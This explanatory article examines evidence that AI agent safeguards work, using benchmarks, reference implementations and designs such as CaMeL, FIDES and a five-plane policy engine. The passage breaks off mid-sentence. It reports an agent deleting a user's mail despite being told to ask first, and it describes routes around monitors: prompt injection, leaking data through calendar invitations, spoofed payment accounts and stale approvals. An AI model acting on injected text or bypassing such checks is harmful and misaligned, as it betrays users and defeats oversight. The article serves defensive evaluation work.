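# What counts as evidence that an AI agent control works: reference implementations and benchmarks

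## What does it mean to say that an agent control works?

An AI agent is a system that combines at least one generative model with software that lets it use tools to act on things outside itself, such as by sending a message, moving a file, booking a room or paying a bill. An agent control is a safeguard meant to prevent, limit, detect or reverse harmful actions by an agent. Examples include permission rules, filters for hostile text, human approval steps, stop buttons and sandboxes, which are closed environments that keep an agent's actions away from anything valuable. Companies rely on controls when they decide how much an agent may do on its own. The evidence that a control "works" can be anything from a short program on a developer's laptop to months of records from a busy office, and these support very different conclusions.

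The definition of an agent used here follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI later in 2026) published the request in January and wanted the answers to inform voluntary guidelines, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*.

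A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, reads that text, recognises a request to use a tool, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. The scaffold also supplies the agent's memory. NIST limited its questions to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions.

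### Three families of control

NIST sorts controls into three families. Model-level controls change the model itself, for example by training it to disregard prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in an email, web page or file for the agent to follow. System-level controls change what surrounds the model, as when a company lets an agent read mail but gives it no tool for deleting any. Human oversight controls involve a person, such as a manager who must approve each payment before the agent can make it.

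These kinds of control overlap. A manager can approve a payment in advance only if software holds the payment until the manager decides, so most human oversight depends on a system-level control.

Consider a company that gives its staff an office agent with access to mail and calendars. Such agents are now ordinary products. Krebs on Security (2026) named Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot among the assistants that can manage an inbox and a calendar. The company's one rule is that a human must approve anything sent outside the company. When the model tries to send a message, the scaffold compares the recipients with a list of company addresses. It sends the message immediately if every recipient is on the list, and otherwise holds it until an employee has read it and approved or refused it.

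### Four claims in one word

In its glossary entry for *security control*, NIST describes a safeguard "designed to protect" a system's information. The definition turns on purpose, so the approval rule counts as a control whether or not it protects anybody. When the agent's vendor tells a customer that the rule works, the vendor may mean any of four things:

1. The rule can be built.
2. The rule, once built, does what its specification says.
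3. The rule, working as specified, reduces harm under the conditions of a test.
4. The rule reduces harm across the deployments in which companies will use it.

Each claim in the list takes in the one above it and adds something, and the addition needs evidence of its own.

One working demonstration is enough to prove that the rule can be implemented. For example, a vendor can show an outgoing message stopping at the approval screen. But this doesn't show what happens to other kinds of messages. A gate that checked the "To" line but not the "Cc" line would pass the same demonstration and still violate its specification.

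To meet its specification, the rule must behave as specified on every input it might face, which engineers check with systematic tests, code review or proof. For *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) wrote the core of a policy engine, the component that decides which actions an agent may take, and ran it on 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, in which one party hands part of its authority to the next. The engine computed the remaining authority correctly every time. However, Tallam simulated the agent and the company systems around the engine, and presents the results as support for the design's internal claims, leaving the evaluation of a full system for later. Code of this kind, which implements a design so that others can inspect, test or copy it, is a reference implementation. It supports a claim of architectural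 feasibility, which means that a design can be built and does what its specification says in at least one setting.

A control can meet its specification and still prevent nothing. Tallam describes an office agent under a rule that requires approval for one named action, sending external email. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and that person receives a calendar invitation containing the meeting's details. The rule has worked as written, but the information has still left the company. Tallam's remedy is to require approval for the capability to send anything outside the company, whichever tool the agent uses, which is why the office agent's rule covers "anything sent" and not only mail. Even this rule fails if the employee at the approval screen approves every request. Checking the code against the specification cannot reveal that failure, because the code still does what the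 specification requires.

To learn whether the rule reduces harm, testers have to run the same agent on the same tasks and attacks, with and without the rule. A control's effectiveness is how much it reduces harmful outcomes under stated conditions, compared with a stated alternative. Here the alternative is having no rule, and the result is specific to the model, tools, mailbox and attacks that the testers chose.

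A control that works in a trial may fail in real use, as Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, found in February 2026. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent with access to her mail, to check with her before acting. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she tried this on a small "toy" inbox and then on her full one, where the agent began deleting messages and she could not stop it from her phone. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that the workflow had run on the toy inbox for weeks. According to Ahmed, the full inbox was too large for the prompts that served as guardrails.

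This is one user's account, and some weeks without incident in a toy inbox are much weaker evidence than a measured effect. But the safeguard was the same in both inboxes, and only the setting had changed. Yue's case also shows why it is useful to ask which family a control belongs to. Her instruction looked like human approval, but under NIST's classification it was prompt engineering, a system-level control. A prompt can instruct the model to wait, but it can't block an action.

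Information security already distinguishes some of these claims. Under NIST's definition of *security control assessment*, assessors determine how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". That covers much of the list, but only for the system or organisation being assessed. Finding all three at one company is good evidence about that company, but it does not establish that a second company, with a different model and different tools, would see the same outcome.

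### Measuring harm and its price

Three rates describe how much protection a control gives and how much it hinders the agent's work. Suppose testers run the office agent on 200 ordinary tasks with no attack, and on 100 attacked cases in which an inbox message contains a hidden instruction to send company data to an outsider. They do this with no control, then with the approval rule, and then with a crude control that refuses every tool call. The numbers in this table are invented.

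| | No control | Approval rule | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked cases | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacked cases in which the attacker succeeds | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Ordinary tasks | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 160 | 144 | 0 |
| Actions refused | 0 | 80 | 600 |
| Refused actions that deserved permission | 0 | 20 | 540 |

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal:

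attack success rate = attacked cases in which the attacker succeeds ÷ all attacked cases

With the approval rule it is 6 ÷ 100, or 6%, against 40% with no control.

Both the numerator and the denominator of an attack success rate need care. *AgentArmor* (2025) divides by the number of attack attempts. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment, divides by the number of cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. When several attacks are tried on a case, *AgentDojo* counts the case as lost if any one of them succeeds. If one of ten attempts on a single case succeeded, the rate would be 10% by attempts and 100% by cases.

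"Succeeds" also needs a definition. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) scored the same 258 recorded attack runs twice. The success rate was 21.7% when the agent only had to use the tool the attacker wanted, and 1.2% when it also had to use the tool in the way the attacker wanted. Under the looser definition, an office agent that ignores an injected instruction and sends the email its user asked for would count as compromised, because the user and the attacker both wanted an email sent.

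Benign utility is the share of ordinary work that the agent still gets done with the control in place and no attack under way:

benign utility = ordinary tasks completed ÷ all ordinary tasks

For the approval rule, the rate is 144 ÷ 200, or 72%. This figure is useful mainly in comparison with the 80% that the agent achieves with no control, which shows that the rule lowers the rate by eight percentage points.

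The false-deny rate, in Tallam's definition, looks only at what the control refused:

false-deny rate = refused actions that deserved permission ÷ all refused actions

The approval rule scores 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. One refusal in four was a mistake.

Other researchers use similar names for different fractions. *MirrorGuard* (2026) reports a false refusal rate, the share of ordinary tasks that a defence wrongly blocks. If each of the 20 mistaken refusals fell on a separate ordinary task, the approval rule would score 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. Shaw's false rejection rate is the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent fails to use every tool the task requires. If those are the 56 unfinished tasks, the rule scores 28%, which includes the 40 tasks the agent could not finish even without a control. Shaw screens each model for basic tool use beforehand to avoid blaming a defence for what the model cannot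 do. The rule's results for the same day can therefore be reported as 25%, 10% or 28%, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which fraction was measured.

The last column of the table shows what goes wrong when developers report only attack success. A control that refuses everything scores 0%, the best possible result, but makes the agent useless. The attack success rate doesn't measure this loss to the user. An extra refusal can lower the rate but never raise it, so a developer who tunes a control for this number alone has an incentive to make it refuse more. Benign utility (0 ÷ 200, or 0%) and the false-deny rate (540 ÷ 600, or 90%) both reveal the problem.

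Milder versions appear in published results. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, tests a guard made of fixed text patterns. None of 64 attacks got past it, but the guarded agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 for the unguarded agent. *Kairos* (2026) compares its own design with rival defences on open-ended tasks. A prompt-injection detector and a defence called Progent held attack success close to Kairos's 1.7%, but the agent completed only 0.6% and 5.8% of its tasks under attack, respectively. Because the paper is evaluating its own design against rivals, its ranking calls for some caution, though completion rates so close to zero are hard to attribute to bias.

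These two results concern work done during an attack. A control can also make an agent much less useful when there is no attack. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a detector whose false alarms cut an agent's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%. The same paper reviews defences for agents' stored memory and finds that most of the underlying studies report the attack success rate and at most one figure for utility.

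None of the three rates measures the harm an agent does when nobody is attacking it. Nobody attacked Summer Yue's inbox, so her deleted messages would not count towards an attack success rate, and a test of benign utility might record the tidying task as complete. NIST's request lists the behaviour of uncompromised models among the security risks of agents, along with hostile inputs and planted backdoors. To cover that risk, testers must also count harmful actions in the runs with no attacker.

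### The question NIST asked

NIST asks in question 2(b) of its request to what degree, "if any", the effectiveness of controls could vary with the capability of the model, the scaffold, the tools, the method of deployment, the use case and the presence of other agents. *SkillGuard* (2026) gives some reason to expect variation. It describes a permission control for skills, the add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. The control lowered the success rate from 87.1% to 80.6% over 124 runs of harmless tasks, but the rate with the Gemini scaffold stayed at 92.9%, so the entire drop came from the other scaffolds. These results show variation in how much the control interferes with harmless tasks, which is easier to measure than variation in the protection it gives.

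NIST also listed nine questions for respondents with little time, and 2(b) is not among them. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that established cybersecurity practice must adapt to agents, but a buyer cannot use that agreement to judge how well a test result will apply in other settings. A company that reads "6%" in a vendor's report on the approval rule still has to decide whether to expect anything near 6% with its own model, calendar software and employees at the approval screen.

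## What does a reference implementation show?

Some designers of agent controls have no figure like that 6% and offer a reference implementation instead. A buyer then has to work out what the working code proves. Engineers wrote reference implementations long before AI agents existed, mostly for reasons that have little to do with measuring harm.

### What working code is good for

One reason to build a reference implementation is to find out whether the design is possible. A design on paper can contain contradictions or depend on information that no component has, and the designer may not notice until the program fails to run. Working code also lets engineers measure overhead, the extra time and computing power that a safeguard adds.

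Writing code forces decisions that a written rule leaves open. For example, the office agent's rule is that a human must approve anything sent outside the company. A programmer has to decide whether a mailing list with one outside member counts as outside, and whether sharing a file counts as sending. If two programmers decide differently, the rule was ambiguous. According to NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?*, people who check a program closely against its specification often find errors and ambiguities in the specification itself, and can report them to the committee that wrote it.

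A reference implementation also helps people write conformance tests, which check whether a product does what a specification requires. The test writers break the specification into narrow requirements and, for each one, write an input and the output a correct product would give. Without at least one implementation they trust, they can't tell whether a failed test points to a fault in the product or in the test.

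A product that fails a valid conformance test doesn't conform to its specification, but one that passes every test may still break the specification on an input nobody tried. NIST's *Conformance Testing 101* explains that the number of possible inputs grows too quickly to test them all. If the approval rule depends on ten yes-or-no features of a message, there are 1,024 combinations to test. With thirty features, there are more than a billion.

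A more serious limit for safeguards is that conformance tests cover only what the specification requires, or as NIST puts it, testing is "bound in scope by the specification". The rule that named only external email could pass every such test and still miss the calendar invitation.

### Running code and the internet standards

The best case for reference implementations comes from the history of the internet. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer makers sold networking systems that did not work with one another's equipment, and international standards bodies tried to replace them with a common set of standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Huston (2021) recalls in *Running Code* that the effort produced a lot of paperwork but only fragmentary implementations, and that it was doubtful whether these could work together. Meanwhile, programmers at Berkeley gave away a working version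 of TCP/IP, the rival set of protocols that the internet runs on. In July 1992, Dave Clark of MIT described the creed of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, as "rough consensus and running code".

The IETF's 1996 rules described an Internet Standard, its highest grade, as a specification with multiple, independent, and interoperable implementations and substantial operational experience. Implementations are interoperable if they can exchange information and use it correctly. The next grade down required at least two such implementations from different code bases.

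A team that writes both the specification and the code can fill gaps in the document from memory without noticing. Another team has only the document, so if its program works with the original, the document was probably clear and complete enough to build from. Two independent implementations are therefore better evidence about a specification than one, however carefully its author tested it.

The IETF later loosened the procedure. *Standards Track Maturity Levels* (Housley, 2011) removed the middle grade and required two independent interoperating implementations, with widespread deployment and successful operation, for the highest grade. Engineers no longer had to file a separate interoperability report, because Housley treated widespread use of several implementations as the measure of interoperability. A specification can enter the standards track at a lower grade, Proposed Standard, usually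 without any implementation. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision, keeps the rules for both grades. The draft was still in its working group's last call in July, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*.

Most specifications stay at the lower grade. Huston counted 4,832 documents on the standards track in August 2021, of which 3,806 were Proposed Standards and only 122 belonged to full Internet Standards. Many of the 3,806 may have working implementations, but the grade doesn't guarantee one. The IETF encourages authors to list known implementations in their drafts. *Improving Awareness of Running Code* (Sheffer and Farrel, 2016) says only that such code "may serve as evidence of valuable experimentation and feedback".

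Even full interoperability doesn't show that a system will work well. Two mail servers that exchange messages correctly will also exchange spam. Huston warns that a standard doesn't guarantee how well the whole system built on it will perform, and that engineers are bad at predicting what will scale. Nobody expected BGP, the protocol through which networks tell each other where to send traffic, to grow as far as it has, while efforts to scale up secure connections have repeatedly disappointed. The IETF asks for operational experience as well as interoperability, and an agent control needs both. Two companies' permission engines could read the same policy file and refuse the same actions, yet both allow an action that the policy's author never thought of.

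### The Five-Plane engine

Tallam's *Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, from June 2026, is a good example because it reports its tests in detail and states their scope clearly. The design divides the control of an agent into five "planes". A reasoning plane decides whether an action may go ahead, and four enforcement planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision with tools that companies already have, such as firewalls and login systems. Besides allowing or denying an action, the reasoning plane can pause or defer it, escalate it to a human, modify the request, narrow the agent's permissions, or roll back something the agent has already done. Every decision leaves a record for auditors.

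Tallam coded the permission model, the decision procedure, these six responses and the record-keeping, but only modelled the agent and all four enforcement planes. In these tests, therefore, no language model chose an action and no real firewall blocked one. The table lists each result with the claim it supports.

| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Authority left at the end of a delegation chain | Correct for 5,000 of 5,000 chains | The code meets its specification |
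| Attempts to delegate authority that the delegator lacks | 5,000 of 5,000 refused | The code meets its specification |
| Time per decision | Mean of about 5 to 15 microseconds | The design can be built, with a fast decision step |
| Reconstruction of events from incomplete records | No action left out in 1,000 of 1,000 workflows | The code meets its specification |
| Detection of a deleted record, simple version | 88.2% of 2,000 deletions | A weakness that the specification predicts is real |
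| Detection of a deleted record, after the fix | 2,000 of 2,000 deletions | The code meets its specification |
| Replay of case studies | The specified response in each reported case | The code meets its specification in those cases |

None of these results supports a claim that the control reduces harm, either in a test or in use.

**Delegation.** Suppose a manager may read mail, send mail and edit a calendar. She lets a planning agent read mail and edit the calendar, and the planning agent lets a helper agent read mail. At each link there is a set of permissions, K. The authority left at the end is whatever all the sets have in common, leaving out permissions that have expired:

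remaining authority = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

The helper can only read mail. If a hostile message causes it to try to send something, the engine should refuse. Tallam generated random chains of up to six links and compared the engine's answers with this formula. The engine made no errors in 5,000 trials, which gives 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 0.06% on chains generated the same way. This is good evidence that the component meets its specification, though Tallam points out that testing is not proof. The tests also take the permissions as given, so they can't detect whether a manager granted too much.

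Over 20,000 iterations with a policy of 32 clauses, the mean time per decision ranged from 4.9 microseconds for chains of four links to 15.4 for chains of sixteen. The abstract's figure of "single-digit microseconds" holds for three of the five chain lengths that Tallam timed. The difference hardly matters in practice, because Tallam expects an agent's action to take at least 100 milliseconds, about 6,500 times the longest of these means.

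The figures are less useful for predicting how overhead would grow. A one-link chain took 11.0 microseconds, more than twice as long as a four-link chain, so something other than length affected the times. The measurements also exclude enforcement, because the enforcement planes were not real. Tallam says the data plane's overhead is the one to watch in a full system.

**Deleted records.** The engine stores its records in a hash chain, where each record contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record before it. Deleting a record from the middle creates a mismatch, but deleting the last one doesn't, because no later record contains its fingerprint. Tallam deleted one record at random in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions and missed exactly those at the end. The design also includes a periodic attestation, a separate confirmation of which record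 is the newest, and with this in place the engine detected every deletion.

The 88.2% detection rate depends on the length of the test logs as well as on the control. The chain alone can't reveal that the last record was deleted, and the chance that a random deletion hits that record is one divided by the number of records. Logs of eight or nine records would produce the 11.8% miss rate. With logs of 1,000 records, the same code would have scored 99.9%. But someone who wanted to hide an agent's latest action would delete the last record deliberately, and the chain alone would miss it every time, so the fix matters much more than the rise from 88.2% to 100% suggests.

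Tallam also replayed some of the paper's own examples. In one, an agent read confidential material and then tried to send a message outside the company in the same session. The engine narrowed the agent's permissions, as the design requires. In another, an agent further down a chain tried to make a change without permission, and the engine blocked it. The engine also rejected a forged delegation.

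These replays show only that the engine gives the answers its specification requires for these inputs. They look most like evidence about harm because each begins with something harmful, but Tallam chose both the attacks and the policy that caught them, there was no live model that might have tried another route, and no other control was tested for comparison.

Tallam calls the gap between these results and a full-system evaluation "the most important open problem the paper leaves", proposes metrics for closing it and invites other researchers to do so.

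By the standard of the internet tradition, the Five-Plane engine is at an early stage. One author wrote the architecture, the code and the tests. The random seed is fixed, so rerunning the program produces the same chains. This helps check the reported results but adds no new cases. A second team would also have to design the language companies use to write their policies, because Tallam only lists what it must express. Two teams working only from the paper could therefore build engines that cannot read each other's policies.

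### What other developers leave unclaimed

Some prototypes come with a comparison. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a software layer that checks and monitors agents controlling robots, and ran 1,000 randomised trials in simulation. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during a task and made it unsafe to go on, robots continued anyway 22.2% of the time, down from 100%.

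Unlike Tallam's tests, these trials can support the claim that a control reduces unsafe behaviour under stated conditions. But rival methods that also check actions in advance filtered them equally well. The new layer did better at detecting violations while an action was under way, with a rate of 61.3% against 0% for the rivals. That 0% is little evidence of how hard the problem is, because a method that only checks actions beforehand could hardly score anything else.

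Qin and colleagues also limit their claims. They write that their paper is not primarily about a complete robot controller or a model's abilities, and they do not compete on how many tasks the robots finish. They designed the system for simulation, with a path to physical robots, so the 96.2% is a result about simulated robots. A factory would need its own trials before relying on that figure.

A paper can discuss how someone might build a reference implementation, and what the trade-offs are, without testing one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) says in its abstract that it will discuss a reference implementation. Its introduction then states that the paper "does not present an implementation or experimental results" and calls its contribution conceptual. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who sees only the abstract could easily count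 the paper as evidence that the control works. The paper offers an argument about what such a control must take into account, chiefly the whole sequence of an agent's actions, and readers have to judge that argument on its reasoning alone.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is much larger and includes a policy engine, sandboxing, human approval, audit logs and tools for detecting unusual behaviour. Microsoft's *NIST RFI* (2026) maps the toolkit to the questions in NIST's request for information about agent security and grades each as "Yes", "Partial" or "Gap". The grade is "Yes" on whether the toolkit includes technical controls and processes, but "Partial" on question 2(b), which covers how far effectiveness varies with the model, the scaffold and the deployment. The comment on 2(b) is that "quantitative effectiveness analysis is missing". The mapping also describes empirical attack studies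 as limited.

Even a "Yes" grade does not establish that a control works. Microsoft produced the mapping in March 2026 with an automated scan that searched the toolkit's files for words such as "sandbox" and "audit" and assigned grades based on explicit references or code examples. The scan did not check how the software behaves when it runs, so a sandbox with a serious flaw could receive the same grade as a sound one. Much of the evidence listed for the "Yes" on technical controls is documentation and demonstrations.

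The totals are 8 "Yes", 15 "Partial" and 2 "Gap". They don't measure how much protection the toolkit provides, and Microsoft doesn't claim they do. It labels the document a self-assessment and tells organisations to carry out their own with qualified auditors. A buyer can't learn from this document how much harm the toolkit prevents, but the missing analysis isn't evidence that the toolkit fails.

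### What one working instance proves

A reference implementation that runs as described proves that at least one working instance of the design exists, which refutes any claim that it can't be done. For example, Tallam's measurements show that software can work out an agent's authority through a chain of sixteen delegations without the decision step slowing the agent down, which someone might reasonably have doubted.

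Three further conclusions are tempting and do not follow.

Unit tests check one component at a time, so passing them doesn't show that a control reduces harm. Summer Yue's agent deleted messages in a mailbox she had given it access to. A permission engine would have stopped the deletions only if somebody had withheld permission to delete or made deletion subject to approval. Otherwise, an engine that worked perfectly would have allowed every deletion and still passed its unit tests. Tallam concedes more generally that an agent that makes poor choices within its authority will keep making them under this architecture.

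A decision in 15 microseconds removes one objection to deploying a control, but a company also needs an agent platform that lets the engine intervene. The Five-Plane design calls for intervention at seven points in an agent's work. According to Tallam, every platform exposes the point when an agent calls a tool, but few expose the most valuable of the seven, when it forms a plan. The company must also turn its unwritten habits into explicit rules, and Tallam thinks businesses systematically underestimate that work. Fast decisions can also be wrong, and the tests include no false-deny rate for real work, so nobody knows how many legitimate actions the engine would block or how often it would interrupt an employee for approval.

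An explanation of how a design would counter a threat does not show that it will do so in use. Tallam lists seven threats and explains in prose how the architecture would stop each of them, then applies the same reasoning to banking, healthcare, software engineering and customer support. The replay names two of the seven. Testers can use the explanations to establish what ought to happen, and Tallam does not offer them as proof of security. But they hold only if the surrounding systems supply the right information. The rule against reading confidential material and then sending a message outside the company works only if the engine can identify which material is confidential. If an employee saves a confidential contract without a confidentiality label, the agent's leak will look like a permitted read followed by a permitted message.

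## Can a proof or a deterministic design replace measurement?

Test results cover only the cases that somebody tried. Some designers of agent controls hope to do better by having ordinary software with fixed rules, instead of the model, decide on each action. That software gives the same answer to the same request every time, whatever text the model has read. If it decides every action, a buyer might not need benchmark results for each new model and attack, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

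Databases offer a good precedent for solving a security problem by design. In the 2000s, attackers got into them by typing commands into web forms, a technique called SQL injection. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues recall in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that programmers solved this with parameterised queries rather than by getting better at recognising hostile input. A parameterised query fixes the database command first and treats anything the user types as data. Language models have no such mechanism, because instructions and data reach them in one stream of text. Narisetty and colleagues therefore argue that software outside the model must enforce the separation.

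A designer who takes this approach can assume the worst about the model. The threat model in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes an agent that obeys every injected instruction, tries every attack in a library and floods its user with approval requests. A control that stops this agent does not depend on the model's good judgement.

### The reference monitor

The idea goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, in which James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource against a policy. A reference monitor has three requirements:

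1. The system always invokes it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough to verify.

For the office agent, the monitor is the code that holds outgoing messages for approval. If the agent can reach the outside world through a web browser, it can send information without invoking the monitor. If it can edit the list of company addresses, it can tamper with the monitor's decisions. If a second language model decides which messages look risky, nobody can verify the monitor, because nobody can check in advance how that model will respond to every message.

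Requiring a monitor to be small makes proof practical. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) checks each tool call with a compact program whose properties are proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One of its examples shows what a proof can add to a test. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The monitor searches its permissions in order and finds a match for a deletion of B, then for a deletion of A. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file.

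A test that deletes B and then A still passes. But if the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and has none left for B. It can also now delete A twice. A tester could easily miss these problems, whereas a proof covers every order of calls. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test their checks. The checks certified all 21 changes that kept every existing workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

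### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. Debenedetti, the first author of *AgentDojo*, co-wrote the paper. CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted data away from the model that does the planning (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026).

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to find a caterer's address in this morning's email and send the caterer the guest list. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

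1. A planning model sees only the employee's request and writes a short program, which fetches the email, extracts the address, fetches the guest list and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary deterministic software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the email's text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns an address.
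4. The interpreter attaches a tag to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
5. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. Some actions that depend on untrusted data need the user's endorsement.

The program's control flow is the choice and order of its steps, and its data flow is the movement of values between them. An attacker's email that asks for the whole mailbox can't add a step, because the planning model never reads it. But the email might cause the second model to return the attacker's address, and the program would then send the guest list there unless the policy check blocked it. Separating the two flows protects the agent's choice of actions, but the company still needs a good policy to protect the values those actions use.

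CaMeL's guarantee holds against an attacker who controls what the agent reads. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the policies are correct. CaMeL also doesn't try to stop attacks that only affect text, such as a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary. Narisetty and colleagues report that no injection on AgentDojo succeeded within CaMeL's threat model.

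This protection reduces utility somewhat. The agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% with no defence, according to Tallam; Narisetty and colleagues; and Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*. Narisetty and colleagues describe the 77% as a result under attack, but the other two papers do not, so it is unclear whether the figure measures benign utility.

The seven-point loss also comes from a single configuration. Yu and colleagues put the loss at between 3 and 32 points across the six model configurations in CaMeL's main evaluation. So even if the security guarantee doesn't depend on the model, the loss that comes with it does, and a buyer can learn the size of that loss only by measuring it.

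### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model choose its next action as it goes. The system labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both:

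{Ann, Bo, Cy} ∩ {Bo, Cy, Di} = {Bo, Cy}

Before each tool call, the software can enforce two policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to that action, and may send information only to people allowed to read it.

These rules would quickly stop an agent that reads email from working, since one untrusted message would taint everything after it. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the planning model needs a fact from the text, a second model, which has no tools, returns it in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so an attacker might change the answer but can't use it to deliver a new instruction.

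With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, practical attacks got through every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. The protection therefore came from enforcing the policy. FIDES's redesigned planner let the agent complete more tasks under enforcement, on average 8% more than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

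### Paths around the monitor

All these guarantees assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor. This is hard to arrange because different tools can have the same effect, and the monitor has to cover all of them. Zheng and Yang (2026) point out in *CONTINUITY* that email, web requests, a browser, a command shell and another agent can all carry the same data out of a company.

Safeguards that each work on their own can also fail when combined. In one of Zheng and Yang's examples, a policy gateway approves a payment to a named merchant. Another component then looks up the merchant's account number but returns the attacker's instead, and signs the result with a genuine signature. The later checks pass because the payment is still of an approved type, and none of them checks that the account belongs to the merchant.

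Zheng and Yang simulated 2,560 attacks of this general kind. The strongest incomplete combination of safeguards allowed harm in 65.6% of them, and their full design allowed none. They wrote both the faults and the design, and they present the figures as conformance results, not as estimates of how often real attacks would succeed.

A monitor can also check an action too early. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies agents that read an approval, prepare a request and carry it out after somebody has withdrawn the approval. When nothing alerted them to the withdrawal, all five models usually completed their tasks with unauthorised effects. The paper's remedy is to make the receiving service check that the agent is still authorised when it carries out the request.

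### Labels that are wrong at the source

A proof about labels assumes that the original labels are correct. If an employee pastes text from a hostile web page into a request, CaMeL and FIDES will treat the text as trusted because it came from the user. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES also trusts data that was left unlabeled by mistake. They found no system in their survey that adequately specified how to assign the original labels.

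Labels can also become inaccurate during a task. In *Agenra*, a tool removes the private fields from a report, and the monitor then treats the result as public. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that "changing a label does not remove secret content". If the tool leaves a salary in the report, the monitor will follow its rules and allow the report to be sent to anyone who may receive public data.

A company can estimate this risk by having people check a sample of its labelled documents. A proof about the monitor cannot establish the error rate, because that rate depends on the company's records.

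### A correct rule that misses its purpose

The policy itself may be wrong. Engineers could prove that no email leaves the company without approval, for any model and any attack, and the proof would still hold if the agent leaked information through a calendar invitation instead. Shivakumar and colleagues write that when a requirement is absent from the policy, the monitor "cannot enforce the missing rule".

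Yu and colleagues measured a similar gap in NOMOS, which turns written policies into fixed rules for tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account in 288 attacked runs, so the attack success rate was 0%. In eight of those runs, however, the agent responded to the injected instruction by paying someone the customer had paid before. The policy allows payments to known payees, so the control worked as specified, but the customer still lost money to a payment nobody had asked for.

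Mistakes also arise when people or models translate a written policy into code. NOMOS uses a language model to propose rules, and Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the proposals for an airline's policy and 13% of those for a retailer's. One instruction to authenticate customers before any action became a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating them. Simple automatic checks caught such defects without a benchmark.

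Those checks can't catch a rule that runs properly but misstates the policy. A telecom company's policy required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found this error, which formal checks had missed, by applying the rule to recordings of successful runs, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

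### Tying approval to effects

Tallam's remedy for the calendar problem is to tie approval to an action's effect rather than to the tool, so any action that sends information outside the company would need approval. In Tallam's refund example, an agent that needs approval for large refunds might issue several small credits instead, but a rule about giving away value would apply to each credit.

This rule is better because a new tool doesn't require a new policy, but somebody still has to record the effects of every tool. Scheduling a meeting sends information outside the company only if an outsider is invited. Editing the description of an existing meeting may also do so, if an outsider is already on the guest list. If the company overlooks that second case, the original gap reappears in the record of tool effects.

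The broader rule may also interrupt people more often, since every small credit now needs approval. Tallam acknowledges that too many approval requests would spoil a customer support service. In Yu and colleagues' tests on travel tasks, one attack succeeded by writing a calendar entry, because the compiled rule was weaker than the written clause it was compiled from. The replayed case studies do not include the calendar attack, so the case for the broader rule rests on argument.

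### Leaks that the proofs leave out

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of a company's data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires that:

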